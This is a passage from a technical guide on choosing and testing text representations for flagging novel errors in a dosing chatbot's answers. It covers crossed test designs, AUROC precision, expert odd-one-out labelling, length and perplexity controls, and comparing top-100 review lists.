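To see how much retrieval mattered, Shahid and colleagues ran the system on 58 ideas that were not new. The full system recognised 89.7% of them. When they skipped step 3 and used the ten papers with the closest vectors, it recognised 10.3%. On average, the full system also used about eight of those ten papers, so the verdict seems to have depended on the one or two papers that the vectors ranked too low. The test doesn't show which papers were decisive. It also included no new ideas, so a system that called everything old would have scored 100%.

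Afzal and colleagues built a similar system for judging the novelty of conference submissions. It ranks cited and newly found papers by vector similarity, has a language model choose 20, and compares their claims with the submission's. On 182 submissions, its conclusions agreed with a human reviewer's in 75.3% of cases, while two human reviewers agreed with each other in 62.8%.

Those figures probably overstate how well the system performs. GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, restated the human reviews and judged the agreement, and the team had designed the system's instructions after studying the same 182 submissions. In a smaller test, three doctoral students compared the system's assessments with those of human reviewers. They preferred the system's in 36% of comparisons and called 41% ties, which is a good result but less striking.

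The system agreed with reviewers' conclusions 24.7% of the time with a simple prompt and 71.5% of the time with a prompt based on how reviewers argue. A clinic would likewise have to explain in its prompt what makes two dosing errors the same.

### What happens when the search misses the match

If a new answer repeats an old one that the search doesn't return, the judge never sees the old answer and will probably call the error new. Gupta and Pruthi's disguised papers showed this effect.

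For the pharmacist, such a miss wastes reading time but doesn't hide a new error. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 answers repeat something on file, the search finds the match for 95% of them, and the judge makes no mistakes. That leaves 495 familiar answers marked as new, almost five times what she can read. But if the judge mistakes C for an error on file, the pharmacist may never see it.

Sending the judge only the answers with high novelty scores to save money would also be a mistake, because "Do not halve the dose" could score too low to reach the judge. If the clinic has 20 known kinds of error, it could avoid the search by describing each in a sentence and giving the judge the list with every answer.

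### Comparing cost and advance knowledge

| Remedy | Main extra cost | What the team must know first | How answer C can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating answers | A language-model call for every answer, old and new | Which fields to record | The restatement drops or corrects the error |
| Splitting into claims | Several thousand tokens per news-length text | What counts as one claim | Each claim looks familiar by itself |
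| Instructing the encoder | Encoding everything again for each instruction | The aspect to compare, in words | The instruction doesn't cover the error |
| Attention Relay | A language model reads every text | A question about the aspect | The answer has no words about kidneys |
| Linear erasure | Labels for a sample, then one matrix multiplication | The nuisance | Other variation still outweighs the error |
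| Choosing features | A large model reads every text | Which features to keep or drop | No feature records the mismatch |
| Judging neighbours | A language-model call for every new answer | What makes two errors the same | The judge confuses it with an old error |

Linear erasure needs the fewest resources, and the pharmacist has the knowledge it requires. Instructions and hand-picked features work best when she can already describe what she is looking for, so they suit a search for more cases of a known problem.

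Erasure can also make the judge more useful by improving the search that supplies its neighbours. In searches between German and Italian with E5-large, the counterpart of a Swiss court summary was among the first ten results 50.3% of the time before erasure and 99.5% after it.

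## How can a team test which representation suits its own review task?

A remedy that works on court summaries may fail on dosing answers, so the clinic has to compare representations on its own outputs. It needs test answers in which the kind of error and the wording vary independently.

### Crossing error kind with wording

| | Usual wording | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar error | A: grams for milligrams, leaflet tone | B: grams for milligrams, casual tone |
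| New error | C: full dose despite failing kidneys, leaflet tone | D: full dose despite failing kidneys, casual tone |

Suppose the clinic collects 100 answers for each cell, keeps them out of the reference set and scores them all. The decisive comparison is C against B. Pairing each C answer with each B answer gives 10,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the C answer scores higher, with ties counting half.

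In the first dosing example, the encoder that shrinks content to a fifth has an AUROC of 0 for C against B. Yet it separates D from A almost perfectly, because D lies 4.04 from the mean and A lies at 0. Many OOD benchmarks, such as the one with BBC and CNN articles, resemble the comparison of D with A, so a score driven by wording can still get a high AUROC on them.

Comparing C with A shows whether a new error changes the score when the wording stays the same. Comparing B with A shows how much the score changes when only the wording differs.

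Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, ran a similar test on political opinions. In the natural version, an encoder had to place a participant's own text closer to a statement that the participant liked more than to one they liked less. For the crossed version, GPT-4o rewrote participants' texts in two ways, keeping the opinion in new words or reversing it in nearly the same words. The table shows how often each encoder put the agreeing statement closer, where guessing would give 50%:

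| Encoder | Natural statements | Crossed statements |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

The weakness is harder to see in natural statements because people who share an opinion often share vocabulary too. But the crossed statements are an extreme case, so the clinic should vary the wording of its test answers about as much as wording varies in its real queue.

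The team should also count the pairs that each representation orders correctly, instead of comparing average distances. Adeola fine-tuned the small encoder described earlier to respond more to facts and less to style. On average, altered copies then lay farther from the original than faithful rewrites did, but the encoder ordered only 29.4% of individual cases correctly.

Image researchers have used crossed designs for some time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) combined several levels of content change with several levels of appearance change, and found that changes in appearance interfered with detectors meant to respond to content. A clinic could likewise test mild, moderate and strong rewording to find how much it takes for B to overtake C.

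### What 100 answers per cell can detect

For n answers in each of two groups, a standard approximation gives the standard error of an AUROC of θ as

√( [θ/(2 − θ) + 2θ²/(1 + θ) − 2θ²] / n )

At θ = 0.70 and n = 100, this is about 0.037, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.77.

If the clinic tested two representations on separate sets of answers, the difference between their AUROCs would have a standard error of 0.037 × √2 = 0.052. It would do better to score the same answers with both, because an unusually hard answer then tends to lower both AUROCs and some of the chance variation cancels. If the two AUROC estimates have correlation r, the standard error of their difference is about 0.037 × √(2(1 − r)).

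A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 0.052 | 0.15 |
| Same answers, r = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.10 |
| Same answers, r = 0.8 | 0.023 | 0.065 |

Even the last row is too imprecise to reliably tell 0.70 from 0.75. Small differences require far more data. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* that detecting a difference of 0.10 between medical tests takes 36 cases per group, while detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 909. They assumed a starting AUROC of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.8 between the tests.

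The clinic doesn't need to know r in advance. The statistics package *pROC* estimates the standard error by resampling, which here would work as follows:

1. Draw 100 answers from B and 100 from C, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both representations' AUROCs on these answers and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the standard deviation of the differences.

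This procedure assumes that the answers are independent, but paraphrases of one mistake are not. Even 100 versions of the kidney error would reveal little about any other error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases, and the clinic should likewise resample whole kinds of error. If each group held 20 kinds with five answers each, and scores within a kind had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise from 0.037 to about 0.064.

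### Obtaining the labels

The clinic can get realistic "new" errors by holding back a kind it already knows. If it removes every spelling error from the reference set, spelling errors become the new kind, and the test examples are still in the chatbot's own wording. The clinic can then repeat the test with a different kind held back.

A language model can reword the familiar errors for cell B, with the same human check used for paraphrases added to the reference set. In *PTEB* (2025), which tests encoders on machine-written paraphrases, people rated how similar each paraphrase was to its original. Only 84% of the French pairs and 70% of the Hausa pairs reached the required similarity.

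Pharmacists should label each error by kind without seeing the novelty scores, and at least two of them should label the same sample. They may disagree about whether ignoring kidney failure and ignoring liver failure are the same kind of error. The clinic needs a written rule for such cases, because this decision changes which outputs count as new.

### Asking experts for the odd one out

Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, argue that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ratings like those that Bhushan and colleagues collected. They showed experts three comments on the same source and asked which differed most in its ideas, ignoring tone, style and length. Teachers helped to write the instructions for each of two datasets:

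- **Mathematical reasoning.** Eleven maths teachers and two language models commented on students' understanding in four classroom transcripts. Ten other maths educators completed 640 odd-one-out tasks.
- **Essay feedback.** Thirty-two English teachers and four language models suggested revisions to 18 student essays. Seven English teachers completed 458 tasks.

Nam and colleagues then tested 36 automatic measures, including 16 encoders. They converted each measure's similarities into the probability that each comment was the odd one out, and used Hellinger distance to compare these probabilities with the experts' choices. Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

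| Method | Mathematical reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each comment | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Encoder (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The encoders did little better than assigning equal probabilities. Nam and colleagues report that the judge improved on other methods by 11% for mathematical reasoning and 18% for feedback, but still fell well short of the experts. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority about 71% of the time on reasoning tasks that the experts found easy. On difficult ones, it agreed 44% of the time by one set of figures in the paper and 35% by another, where guessing would give 33%. The researchers recommend using the judge to reduce experts' workload, not to replace them.

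The table probably understates what the encoders can do. For comments X, Y and Z, the conversion is

P(X is the odd one out) = sim(Y, Z) / [sim(X, Y) + sim(X, Z) + sim(Y, Z)]

Suppose the similarity between Y and Z is 0.9 and the other two similarities are 0.8. X is the farthest from the others, but its probability of being the odd one out is only 0.9/2.5 = 0.36. An encoder that picked the expert's choice every time with these similarities would have a Hellinger distance of 0.632, worse than the judge's 0.541. The judge named the odd one out directly, without converting similarities to probabilities. When GPT-4.1 gave pairwise similarities that went through the same formula, its distance rose to 0.624. The clinic should therefore count how often the answer farthest from the other two is the one its pharmacists chose.

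Nam and colleagues also rewrote two informal comments on mathematics in a formal style. The similarity between the comments rose by 17–82% with five encoders and changed by no more than 5% with two judges. This fits the other evidence on style, but the test used only one pair of comments, and the rewriting dropped some detail about how the students were counting.

The pharmacists could do the same odd-one-out task with three answers to one question: a milligram error in leaflet tone, a milligram error in casual tone and a kidney error in leaflet tone. With an encoder that mainly captures wording, the casual answer would be the odd one out.

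### Length, perplexity and other controls

A novelty score should beat rankings that need no representation. The clinic can compute four of them on the same answers:

| Control | How to rank the answers | What it means if the novelty score does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Length | By difference from the typical length on file | The score may only be detecting length |
| Perplexity | From highest to lowest perplexity | Improbable wording may explain the result |
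| Word overlap | By the fewest words shared with the closest answer on file | Comparing vectors adds nothing to comparing words |
| Random order | By lottery | The score doesn't help to find new errors |

Text length can account for most of a score's ability to separate two groups of texts. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026), a score based on a language model's hidden states separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When both groups had the same mix of lengths, the AUROC was 0.530.

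To match lengths, the clinic can sort answers into narrow length ranges and keep equal numbers of B and C in each. It should then check that length alone no longer separates the two groups. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) used this kind of matching to study false answers, and length alone had AUROCs of 0.500 to 0.530 afterwards. Matching also discards data. For another of Saghir's scores, only 30% of the spam dataset remained, so the matched result describes only messages of lengths found in both groups.

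Perplexity can outperform distance-based detectors. *AP-OOD* (2026) compared detectors on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using five kinds of unfamiliar text. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.653 for nearest-neighbour distance.

An AUROC below 0.5 doesn't prove that wording drives the score. Saghir used hate speech as the new data, matched lengths, and obtained an AUROC of 0.444 from distance. But a trained classifier reached 0.644 on the same features. The hateful posts had a more distant average vector but varied less around it.

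For example, suppose familiar answers have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, so their squared distance from their mean averages 100. If new errors are centred 3 units from that mean but have a variance of only 0.85 in each direction, their squared distance averages 9 + 85 = 94. Most of them would look more familiar than the average familiar answer. Comparing C with A can reveal this problem, because both have the usual wording.

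### New error kinds in the first 100 reviews

AUROC evaluates the whole ranking, but the pharmacist reads only the first 100 answers. The clinic should also count how many new kinds of error appear among those 100.

Suppose a queue of 10,000 answers contains ten new kinds of error. One appears in 200 answers, and the other nine appear in five answers each. A score that ranks the 200 common errors first and everything else in random order has an AUROC of about 0.91 for new errors. But the pharmacist would find only one new kind in the top 100 answers, while a random sample of 100 would contain 1.3 on average.

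The crossed test can't provide this count, because its four cells are equally large while new errors are rare in a real queue. The clinic can instead mix held-back errors into a batch of past answers at a realistic rate. It should repeat this with different kinds of errors held back, since a single count depends heavily on luck.

### Comparing and merging two top-100 lists

Two representations with similar AUROCs may send the pharmacist different answers. The simplest comparison is the number of answers that their top-100 lists share. Some papers report Jaccard similarity instead. For two lists of equal length that share a fraction o of their items, *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) gives the conversion

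Jaccard = o / (2 − o)

Two lists of 100 answers that share 60 have a Jaccard similarity of 0.43. Two lists of 100 drawn at random from a queue of 10,000 would share one answer on average.

Encoders can be similar overall and still produce different short lists. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, compared the ten passages that different encoders retrieved for the same query. Most pairs of encoders shared fewer than seven passages (a Jaccard similarity below 0.5), although most pairs scored high on a measure of overall similarity. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (2026), contrastively trained encoders shared about 27 to 31 of a text's 50 nearest neighbours. Both studies compared the nearest texts, whereas a review list contains the farthest, so the clinic has to measure the overlap between its own review lists.

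The comparison also needs a baseline. The clinic can score the queue twice with the same encoder, using a different random half of the reference set each time. If those two lists share only 65 answers, an overlap of 60 with another encoder's list is unremarkable.

To see which list is more useful, the pharmacist should count the new kinds of error among the answers that appear on only one of them.

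Merging makes sense when both representations put C above B more often than not and each finds errors that the other misses. Distances from different encoders have different scales, so the clinic should merge ranks rather than raw distances. Averaging ranks helps when both scores detect the same errors but vary randomly in different ways. If each score has an AUROC of 0.70 and both are normally distributed with equal spread, averaging the standardised scores raises the AUROC to about 0.77 when their random variation is independent, but only to 0.71 when that variation has a correlation of 0.8.

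Averaging the ranks works badly when each representation detects different errors. An answer ranked 5th by one and 5,000th by the other has an average rank of about 2,500, so the pharmacist never reads it. Taking answers alternately from the top of each list would keep it. But if one representation mainly detects differences in wording, alternating gives it half of the 100 places, and old mistakes may fill them.

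### Checking against errors found later

Constructed test errors can make a score look better than it is. A language model that inserts a kidney error may also change the answer's style, so the score may detect the editing rather than the error. The clinic can control for this by having the same model edit the familiar answers too, with instructions to leave their errors in place. If the answers with constructed errors no longer stand out from these edited answers, the earlier result came from the editing.

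People can also only construct mistakes they have thought of, which may be more obvious than the mistakes they miss and easier for an encoder to register. Holding back some kinds of real errors for the test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the team only has records of errors someone noticed.

Choosing the best of many encoders, layers and distances on one test set also inflates the winner's result. The clinic should therefore fix the representation, the distance and the direction of the score before it tests on new data. After an inconclusive earlier trial, Saghir did this for a set of online comments and reported both results. The distance score again ranked toxic comments as slightly more familiar than harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.467.

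The clinic should save each answer's score and rank on the day the answer enters the queue. If a patient complaint or another check later reveals a new kind of mistake, the pharmacist can look up how that answer scored and ranked. The pharmacist should use the saved score rather than one recomputed with a reference set that already contains the mistake.

Errors that the pharmacist found by reading the top of the list can't count in this check, because they were selected for their high scores. She could find others by reading a small random sample each week. With ten later errors and thousands of familiar answers, an AUROC near 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.09. That is precise enough to identify a score that ranks most new errors near the bottom, but not to choose between two similar encoders.
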